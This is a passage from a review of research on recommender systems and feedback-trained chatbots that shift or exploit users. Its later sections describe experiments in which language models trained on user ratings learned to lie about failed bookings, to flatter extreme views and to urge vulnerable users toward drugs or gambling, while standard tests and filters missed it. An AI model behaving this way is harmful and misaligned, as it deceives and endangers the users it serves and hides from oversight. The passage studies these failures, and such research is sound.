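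One of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples had three groups and a steady supply of new users. Under ordinary training, its only stable outcomes had a single group dominating. The user base in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed also collapsed to one type of reader.

In the simulations in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), the group that started out larger could dwindle, even while supplying more new users, if the system happened to make fewer errors on the smaller group. Increasing the smaller group's share then lowers the average loss. A system trained on approval could similarly end up with a larger share of users who are easy to please.

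Safeguards against changing people's preferences may not detect this. Carroll and colleagues' penalty compares a user's preferences with what they would otherwise have been, and in the newsletter example the two are identical for every reader. Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst-served group above a chosen minimum size, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. In their model, this can keep the smaller groups from leaving, though average performance is somewhat worse.

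In the abstract for a Stanford Cyber Policy Center talk, *Demand-Driven Ideology on YouTube in the 2020 Election and Beyond*, Munger argues that changes in the makeup of YouTube's audience influence which videos get made and by whom. Viewers who left because of the videos available may then have even less reason to return.

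## Field experiments on whether feeds change opinions and tastes

Random assignment removes most of the selection problem if dropout is low or similar across groups. The simplest such experiments changed one number shown on a screen.

### A predicted rating that pulls the real one

Many sites predict how a user will rate something, show her the prediction and later ask for her own rating. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) tested whether the prediction affects her rating. According to *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, participants in the 2003 study gave very consistent ratings when they re-rated films without seeing a prediction. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

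Those people were recalling films they had seen before the study, so they may have relied on the number when they couldn't remember a film well. In their first experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues instead asked 206 people to rate a sitcom episode they had just watched. Everyone watched the same episode of a little-known show and rated it out of 5. Before rating it, most of them saw a made-up system rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, and the researchers told some of these people that the system was still in early development. In later experiments, the researchers used a real recommender's predictions, shifted up or down, and also had people rate jokes.

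Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) reported in the journal article *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* that viewers' own ratings moved towards the rating they were shown. The shift grew in proportion to how much the displayed rating had been distorted. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so it wasn't only an effect of having seen a number.

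If seeing a predicted rating pulls viewers' own ratings toward it, any system that learns from ratings can look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a show 3 stars, but the site predicts 4 and her rating moves 30% of the way toward that. She gives it 3.3 stars, so the site records an error of 0.7 instead of 1. If the same thing happens with every rating, the site's recorded errors all shrink by 30%, although its predictions are no better. The workshop paper warns of this, and also of biased ratings contaminating the data the system learns from.

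In this example, the site still does best by predicting 3, which gives zero error, so a learner scored on accuracy has no incentive to distort its predictions. But the company has a reason to display them, since a version of the site that shows predictions will look more accurate than one that hides them. If the company instead scores the system on its average rating, the system has an incentive to inflate its predictions, because each extra star displayed adds 0.3 stars to the score.

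Ratings biased by a displayed prediction are hard to correct afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes correcting them by algorithm as "very problematic", most likely because the prediction's effect varies so much between users and items. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius and colleagues found that showing the prediction as a graphic caused less bias than showing it as a number, though none of the designs removed the bias.

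The viewer may have given the show a higher rating because she liked it more, or she may have liked it as much as she would have anyway and then adjusted her answer. A system that learns only from the rating can't distinguish between these cases.

### Six months of film recommendations

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) studied what people expected of films they hadn't seen. They ran their experiment on MovieLens, a free, noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

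For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them in threes by predicted rating. In each group, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that could appear only in surveys, and one control that the site would neither recommend nor ask about. The surveys showed a film's title and poster and asked users what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. This reminded users that the film existed without telling them whether the site predicted they would like it. Any effect on the recommended films beyond the effect on the surveyed films must therefore come from something other than the reminder.

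Within the trios they encountered, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey films and 3.2% of the films in the recommendation group. (The paper's introduction gives the 1.8-point effect of recommendation as a gain over the control films, but the results table adds it to the effect of the survey.) On a looser measure that counted every film a user rated, the reminder from the survey had a larger effect, adding 1.1 percentage points, and the recommendation added a further 1.3.

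The effect on beliefs was much smaller. On average, a recommendation didn't make users more certain about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It had a detectable effect only when they had been very unsure about the film. Even at the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that it moved the expected rating only about 0.055 points closer to the prediction, on a scale that goes up to 5.

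This is probably an underestimate, because the surveys measured beliefs only about unwatched films and so left out cases where a recommendation convinced a user to watch the film. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%.

All of this could happen without a change in taste. In Aridor and colleagues' model, how much a user will enjoy a film is fixed, but she doesn't know it until she watches. Watching one film also makes her surer how much she would enjoy similar ones, and people tend to choose films they are surer about. She could therefore watch a lot of heist films because the site recommended one, even though she likes them no more than before.

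### Turning the algorithm off at Meta

Users can't check an opinion about immigration or a war the way they can check a guess about a film, by watching it. The largest experiment on whether feeds affect such opinions took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and other academics, working with Meta, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts at the top. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes.

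Related studies with Meta, on posts that other users had reshared and posts from like-minded sources, also found no effect on people's attitudes. Liu and colleagues' short experiments on a copy of YouTube did not detect any polarization either.

Critics have questioned how much we can learn from the Meta studies. The title of one commentary in *Science*, "Independence by permission", refers to the researchers' reliance on the company they were studying. A platform can also change its algorithm during an experiment without the researchers knowing, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2024 letter to *Science* by Bagchi and colleagues on this problem. If Meta was running an unusual version of its algorithm around the election, the experiment compared the chronological feed with that version rather than the normal one.

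Independence wouldn't solve another problem, which is that the experiment took the algorithm away from people who were already using it. If a newspaper persuaded its readers years ago, cancelling their subscriptions may not bring back their old views. We would expect a null result if the algorithm had no effect, but also if it had a lasting effect before the experiment began.

### Turning it on and off at X

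Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, to test the effects of switching users to the algorithmic feed and away from it. X users could choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that adds posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of the accounts they do follow. Before the experiment, about 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one.

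The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before. This created two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and finished the study, 580 had switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 had stayed on the chronological one. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, about half had switched to the chronological one.

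This table shows the results for the four groups, before any statistical adjustment. The figures are percentages, except in the priorities row, which shows an average score out of 100.

| | Kept chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Kept algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
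| Thought investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched the algorithm on ended up much like those who had used it all along, while those who never switched it on differed from both groups.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined the questions into indexes, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) and moved an index of all the questions on policy and current news by 0.12 in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person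 but could matter across a large population.

Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06, which wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and moved the opinion index by 0.02, in the same conservative direction as switching it on. The published p-value for the opinion change, 0.453, implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, so this group was large enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching on.

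Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards one party than the other. Both may be harder to change in seven weeks than an opinion on a current news story.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers recruited participants through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on their assigned feed. About 85% said they did so always or most of the time. Among the smaller group with a browser extension that recorded their feed, 89% were on the assigned setting. The main analysis compares people by assigned feed, so people who ignored their assignment would tend to make the groups look more alike. Estimates that adjusted for this were very similar to the main results.

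Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. That is a dropout rate of 17.8%, although the paper reports 21.8%. Dropout was almost the same for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch feeds (22.7%) than among those who didn't (20.9%). To check whether this difference could explain the findings, the researchers calculated *Lee bounds*, which show how much a result could change if the extra people who stayed in one group were those with the most extreme answers. They concluded that selective dropout didn't explain the effects.

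The questions on policy, Trump and Ukraine appeared only in the second survey, so the study didn't track how each person's views on these subjects changed. The researchers instead inferred the change from differences between randomly assigned groups, which depends heavily on the groups having been alike at the start. They found no important imbalance in what they measured beforehand, such as age, education and party.

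The main weakness is that the positive result depends on few people. The 5.5-point difference on the Trump investigations corresponds to about 32 of the 580 people who switched the algorithm on. The effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test differences between these groups reliably. The combined index has a p-value of 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a replication in a larger sample would be useful.

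### Following an account and keeping it

The browser extension captured the first 100 posts that each participant would see under each setting. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological feed, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%, respectively.

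The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts in the feed from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Liberal posts were still more common, but the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and people mostly saw posts from their own side.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of the accounts people choose to follow. For example, the algorithm might show a user a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she might like it and follow the activist. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows. In their explanation, people who had used the algorithm for years already followed such accounts, and switching it off did not remove them.

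People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, while people who switched it off followed much the same kinds of account as before. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment.

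The numbers are small here too, because fewer than half of the participants shared their account names. About 32 of 270 people in the group whose algorithm was switched on followed a conservative account, compared with 23 of 286 in the group that kept it off.

It is also unclear whether following these accounts changed anyone's opinions. Someone might see activists' posts in the algorithmic feed, become more conservative and follow the activists as a result. The feed would then have changed their opinion before they followed anyone. Researchers could test this by letting some people use the algorithmic feed without being able to follow new accounts.

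### Why the two directions might differ

According to a press release from *Nature*, *Social sciences* (2026), the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed". The experiment supports this only indirectly. Each participant had one assigned feed throughout, so the researchers never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. They inferred persistence by comparing people who had avoided the algorithm before the study with people who had been using it.

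Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and the participants who had done so were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they accept that they can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control. Someone who has deliberately avoided an algorithm might react more strongly to it than someone who never thought about the setting.

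A cleaner test would start with people who use the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for all of them for seven weeks, and then switch it off for a random half. If the change in opinions persists because of the accounts they followed in those weeks, the two halves should still hold similar opinions some weeks later.

Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation fairly well, because leaving removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. A similar study during the 2020 election found fewer self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving also changes how people spend their time and where they get their news, so these studies can't show that the accounts were responsible.

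### Reordering posts that people were already getting

Changes to an algorithmic feed can still influence people who already use it. In a 2025 experiment on X's algorithmic feed, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to raise or lower the position of posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. They found that this influenced affective polarization.

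Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, but they tested a different change from Piccardi and colleagues, who reranked the posts most likely to affect how people felt about the other party. Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's two feeds, which changes almost everything they see at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and activism, and some of these changes could cancel out. The reranking experiment therefore shows that the order of posts can affect partisan hostility, but not how much hostility X's own ranking produces.

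It also makes the Meta result harder to explain by supposing that long-term users of an algorithm can no longer be influenced. A chronological feed may have failed to change their views because it still contained much of the material that had shaped those views, or because its various effects cancelled out.

### Whether the feed gains from changing its users

The X experiment provides fairly good evidence on whether people changed, one of the four questions to ask of every case, but much less on whether the change helped the algorithm. Engagement rose among the people whose opinions shifted, but their new feed also showed them posts with nearly five times as many likes, so they would probably have used X more even if their opinions hadn't changed.

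Researchers could test this by showing both groups the same posts at the end of the seven weeks. If the people who had switched the algorithm on still clicked more, changed views or habits might explain it. If they clicked no more than the others, the extra engagement probably came from the posts the algorithm had picked.

The experiment also doesn't show why the algorithm came to favour conservative posts, because randomly assigning people to an already trained feed can't show what its training rewarded. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. On his reading, the algorithm promotes political posts that get a strong reaction, and in that period those posts happened to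 be more conservative. It could do this even if its training didn't reward the later change in users' opinions.

The company's preferences may also have influenced the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on what a platform's owner wants, but they also cite a 2022 study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The experiment is not evidence that the algorithm planned to change anyone.

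The rating experiments come closer to linking a change in people to a better score, because the recorded error falls when a prediction pulls a user's rating towards it. But the researchers distorted the predictions themselves, so no system had to learn that doing so would improve its score.

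## Language models trained on user feedback that single out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots that learned to manipulate users during training, unlike the rating experiments, in which people decided how to distort the predictions. The chatbots were tuned on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and they learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage gambling and drug use. When only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to treat everyone else properly. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

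Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which are free, keep arriving, and can help a chatbot suit its answers to each person. But this personalization is also risky, because a user may mention her job, her marriage and her debts, and training can then teach the chatbot which answers people like her rate highly. A chatbot usually has no information about paid raters, so training on their ratings can only teach it which answers raters in general prefer.

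Williams and colleagues call a user *gameable* if harmful means can lead her to give positive feedback.

### A loop of conversations and ratings

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in April 2024 after training it to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Each round of training then had four steps:

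1. The chatbot took part in a batch of conversations, typically 160.
2. A second language model predicted how the user would rate each of the chatbot's replies, from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, which gives ten of each in a batch of 160. They dropped the rest.
4. A training algorithm made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.

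The next round used the adjusted chatbot, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The algorithm was *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO). It can learn from individual answers labeled good or bad, such as those with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whereas ordinary RLHF needs someone to compare two answers to the same message.

The chatbot gets no instructions in this loop on how to win a higher rating. Almost all of its replies were harmless at the start, and new behaviour could come only from random variation between replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues had not expected this, because Meta's safety training should have prevented many of the highest-rated replies. A simpler method that only imitates the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

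### Four kinds of conversation

In *therapy-talk*, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence, and rates its single reply. In the first version, every user wanted encouragement. One was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her on avoiding detection.

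In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event for the user, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea, or to ask for more details as if nothing had happened. Even a user who isn't gullible could believe the false claim, because the error is hidden. The chatbot's instructions also pointed out this loophole, stating that if it didn't mention an error, "the user will not know that there was an error".

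The user in *action-advice* is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying online gambling. After the chatbot's first reply, the simulation determines whether she does it, and her later messages and ratings reflect how it went. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

In the *political-questions* setting, liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users prefer answers that match their ideology. The chatbot has to infer a user's politics from her question. It was already rather sycophantic before this training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

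### Making most of the users sensible

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement in a bad habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into gameable and non-gameable groups.

One difference between gameable and non-gameable users was in their predicted ratings. In the conversations about overspending, for example, the model that predicted ratings was told that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm her decision to overspend, and that a non-gameable user would like it to tell her not to.

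Gameable and non-gameable users also differed in the notes the chatbot received about them before each conversation. These notes, which it had supposedly made during earlier sessions, covered the user's age, job, history and character. They described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced by it, and non-gameable users as people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the gameable group shrank.

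In two test conversations, a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users advised the same restaurant owner, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job through exhaustion. It urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but reminded him of the dangers and suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

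### Why it pays to treat people differently

An example with invented numbers shows why training can produce this pattern. Suppose an honest answer earns an average reward of 0.8 from an ordinary user and 0.3 from a gameable one. A harmful answer earns 0.1 and 0.9. If 2% of users are gameable, the averages are:

| Policy | Reward from ordinary users | Reward from gameable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
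| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Harmful with gameable users only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

A chatbot that gave everyone the same kind of answer would get much better feedback by being honest. If it can tell which users are vulnerable, it gets even better feedback by giving harmful answers only to them, who make up 2% of users. The company's average feedback score would rise by only 0.012, which the company could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

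The gain can drive the training despite being small, because the training doesn't work on the overall average. In a single conversation with a gameable user, switching to the harmful answer gains 0.6. Selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations also gives these users influence out of proportion to their number. A batch of 160 conversations would include about three with gameable users. In the example, an honest answer to one of them would probably score in the bottom ten, and a harmful answer in the top ten. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) makes a similar point, that this way of selecting conversations can bring even a rare harmful strategy into the training if the strategy scores well among the 160.

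The reward for a harmful answer arrives at once, so myopic training is no protection. But the chatbot does have to recognise gameable users fairly reliably. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, a harmful answer has the higher expected reward when

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 0.54. If half of all users are gameable, a clue only slightly more common among them is enough to pass that threshold. If 2% are gameable, the clue has to be about 57 times as common among gameable users as among the rest.

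### Clues that identify a gameable user

Notes that describe someone as easily convinced come close to telling the chatbot who is gameable. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other clues, with half of the users gameable:

- **Obvious differences in the message.** They removed the notes but left it fairly clear from a user's opening message which group she belonged to. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes.
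- **Subtle differences in the message.** The chatbot struggled to separate the groups from one message but had no trouble when the conversation had two turns.
- **Identical openings.** The chatbot could learn a user's type only from how she responded during the conversation. It often got this wrong, giving harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
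- **Favourite colour.** The notes implied that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. Again the chatbot learned faster than it had from notes on character.

The colour result means that a company couldn't solve the problem by deleting words like "gullible" from a chatbot's memory, because the model could learn to single out users by any other trait that goes with generous ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may even slow this learning, because a safety-trained model is more careful with such a person.

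But these runs used an even split of users, so they don't show that a subtle clue would be enough when only 2% are gameable. The 2% result comes from notes that practically labelled the gameable users. With an even split, the chatbot gains from acting on a guess only slightly better than chance, but acting on the same guess would lower its reward if nearly everyone gave sensible feedback. Williams and colleagues also expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the share of gameable users.

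### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. This made little difference, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that general examples of good answers don't conflict much with harmful behaviour that appears only with certain users.

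They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and keep harmful ones from counting as good examples. They tested four versions of this filter:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful
- the same question with a long list of principles to check the replies against
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with the filter removing any conversation that scored above 2
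- the plain question again, but with the harmful conversations added to the training as bad examples instead of being dropped

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. The benefits of the 5-point score and the bad examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

With filtering, the booking-assistance chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the destination. This is arguably worse for the company, because a traveller will eventually discover that she has no ticket, but someone who has changed her mind about the trip may never suspect anything. The filter missed much of this deception even though its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of what to catch.

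The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions, where it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. This can happen gradually. If the filter lets through a reply that calls a gambler's plan understandable, and gameable users rate it highly, the next version of the chatbot will produce more replies like it. Some of those will be slightly more encouraging, and the filter would have to catch each small increase to stop the drift.

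Researchers have since proposed other remedies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) mentions rewards designed to discourage deception and methods in which a model monitors itself. Neither would necessarily catch encouragement that contains no false statement.

### Standard tests that barely moved

A company would normally test a chatbot before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often stayed about the same, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

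This makes sense if the harmful behaviour depends on a clue that the tests don't contain. Quiz questions don't include notes about the user, such as that he is lonely and trusts his therapist completely. Engineers call a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger a *backdoor*. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one.

Adding safety data made the tests more misleading. It improved the models' scores without reducing the harm in therapy-talk conversations, so a company that relied on the scores would have thought the safety data had worked.

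The harmful behaviour carried over to types of problem that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to a different setting altogether. A model trained on action-advice, for example, also lied about bookings. A better check is to have people or another model read the chatbot's replies to users like those in its training data. This worked well for therapy-talk and political-questions, but less well for the subtler steering in the other two settings. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't have access to those conversations.

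### Reasoning that defends the trained answer

A chatbot that singles out gullible people looks as if it is planning to exploit them. Williams and colleagues examined this by asking a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training.

In its written reasoning, the model nearly always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that he needed the drug for his job and that validating his beliefs would "keep him coming back to therapy". In a few other cases, its stated goal was to control the user, and it didn't mention his welfare. The researchers also invented a user whose notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. Only one of 20 responses advised against taking it, and this was the only time they saw written reasoning lead the model away from harmful advice.

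Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that it also became more common when a model wrote out its reasoning throughout training.

These texts are weak evidence that the model planned its behaviour. The researchers point out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. They also pressed the model repeatedly in the prompt for the root of its motivation, because its explanations were otherwise vague, and a model that has to supply a motive will write one. The ratings alone could have taught it to link certain notes with certain replies. The study shows that a chatbot can learn the behaviour because it is rewarded, but not whether the chatbot plans it.

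### Other models and longer conversations

Williams and colleagues repeated the training on the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of models that Google released in 2024. Harmful behaviour rose substantially in all three, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the training than they had for Llama.

They also tried planning over conversations of up to ten steps, where one might expect more elaborate manipulation. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm over the usual one or two steps. They attributed this to their algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with a better one.

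Eshuijs and colleagues carried out the most direct follow-up. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on modified versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions. Half of the users in each setting were gameable. They replaced KTO with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to each message (five here) and favours those that score better than the rest. This makes a rare harmful reply harder to learn, because the model has to produce it among the few replies sampled for one user. GPT-4.1-mini rated how harmful the replies were, and the researchers measured how much worse the replies to gameable users were.

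Models still learned to exploit gameable users, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited them less in therapy-talk, where the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, and more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the link between model size and harm. The results resembled those of therapy-talk only when they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning, such as a note that someone is easily influenced, and at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This fits the earlier finding that a chatbot learned faster from a favourite colour than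 from a description of a gullible person.

The protection in therapy-talk came from safety training rather than model size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

The models' behaviour before training did not predict which models would turn harmful. Of the seven safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues examined, only a sycophancy test did, and it predicted the results well in action-advice but not in therapy-talk.

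The 11 models are fairly old and small, and five of them belong to one family, Qwen1.5. Experiments on newer chatbots have mostly tested something else. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in their instructions and tested whether they used a customer's troubles to reach it. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 airline voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without the sales goal, but when given the goal of promoting the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited her tight finances as a reason to take it.

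Fourteen of the models promoted the option they had been told to, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted it in at most 2.1% of its replies. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned financial strain than when they said money was no problem. Anxiety raised the rate by 6.7 points. But models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than those who said they did.

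The study by Jiang and colleagues shows that many recent models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument, so training on ratings wouldn't have to teach them that skill from nothing. It isn't a replication, because the models got their goal from an instruction and weren't trained on customers' ratings. The study also tested ways of detecting the exploitation. Language models that read a reply and judged it, much like the filters of Williams and colleagues, averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%.

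### What the simulated users can show

The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the prompts for these training experiments. A simulated overspender rates encouragement highly because its prompt tells it to, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same, or whether they would do it consistently enough for a chatbot to learn from them.

Williams and colleagues accept much of this. In their forum summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, they call the assumption that all users are gameable "highly unrealistic". They also call it unrealistic for the booking tool to fail every time, or for harmful actions always to turn out well. But they argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough. Some people prefer answers that confirm their views, some rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and users can't penalise errors they don't see.

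The defence is reasonable, but the 2% runs also simplified things other than the number of gameable users. Real people are inconsistent, and someone might welcome encouragement to drink on Friday and resent it on Monday. Most people never press a rating button, and a chatbot's notes about them will be less tidy than a list of character traits. These differences would weaken the signal. But a company with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 from a 2% minority, far more than any of these experiments used.

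The chatbot didn't have to do harm to earn high simulated ratings either. Eshuijs and colleagues analysed what earned high ratings in their version and found that, in the two advice settings, asking the user questions could also raise a reply's rating. Some of the larger models got high ratings from gameable users with fairly harmless replies.

Feedback from real users can also reward unintended behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions said "bye" more often, because users tended to give that reaction at the end of a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team that decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, partly because they rewarded the flattery common in goodbyes. These cases make it more plausible that a model trained on real ratings would learn to exploit their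 weaknesses, but neither involves singling out vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. This at most suggests that the training contributed, since those platforms may also have attracted more vulnerable users or had weaker safety training. An experiment that repeatedly trained a therapy chatbot on real people's approval could settle the question, but it would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

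### Finding a weakness or creating one

Most of these results involve exploiting people as they are. A therapy-talk conversation has one reply and one rating, and the simulated user's wish for encouragement is fixed before the chatbot writes anything. The chatbot learns which users have that wish but doesn't create it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to someone's values. In booking-assistance, the user does acquire a false belief and rates the chatbot more highly because of it, but her standards stay the same.

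Action-advice comes closest to changing the person. The user begins undecided, the chatbot's reply makes her more likely to act, and how she feels afterwards affects her later rating. The simulation guarantees that she will feel good about acting. The reward therefore depends on a change in what the user does and how she feels, much as it depended on a change in the simulated readers when Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarized them.

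It is also unclear how much of the learning depended on that later rating. Users may have liked an encouraging first reply, in which case the chatbot would have learned to encourage them even without the later rating. Researchers could check by making the harmful action turn out badly in half of the training runs. If the chatbot learned to encourage the action only in the runs where it turned out well, the training must have rewarded the change in the user.

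Even that test would cover only a two-turn conversation. A real user who takes up gambling on a chatbot's advice might return a month later wanting reassurance about her losses, and give high ratings to a chatbot that provides it. Using the chatbot would then have made her gameable. This couldn't happen in these experiments, because every conversation began with a new simulated user.

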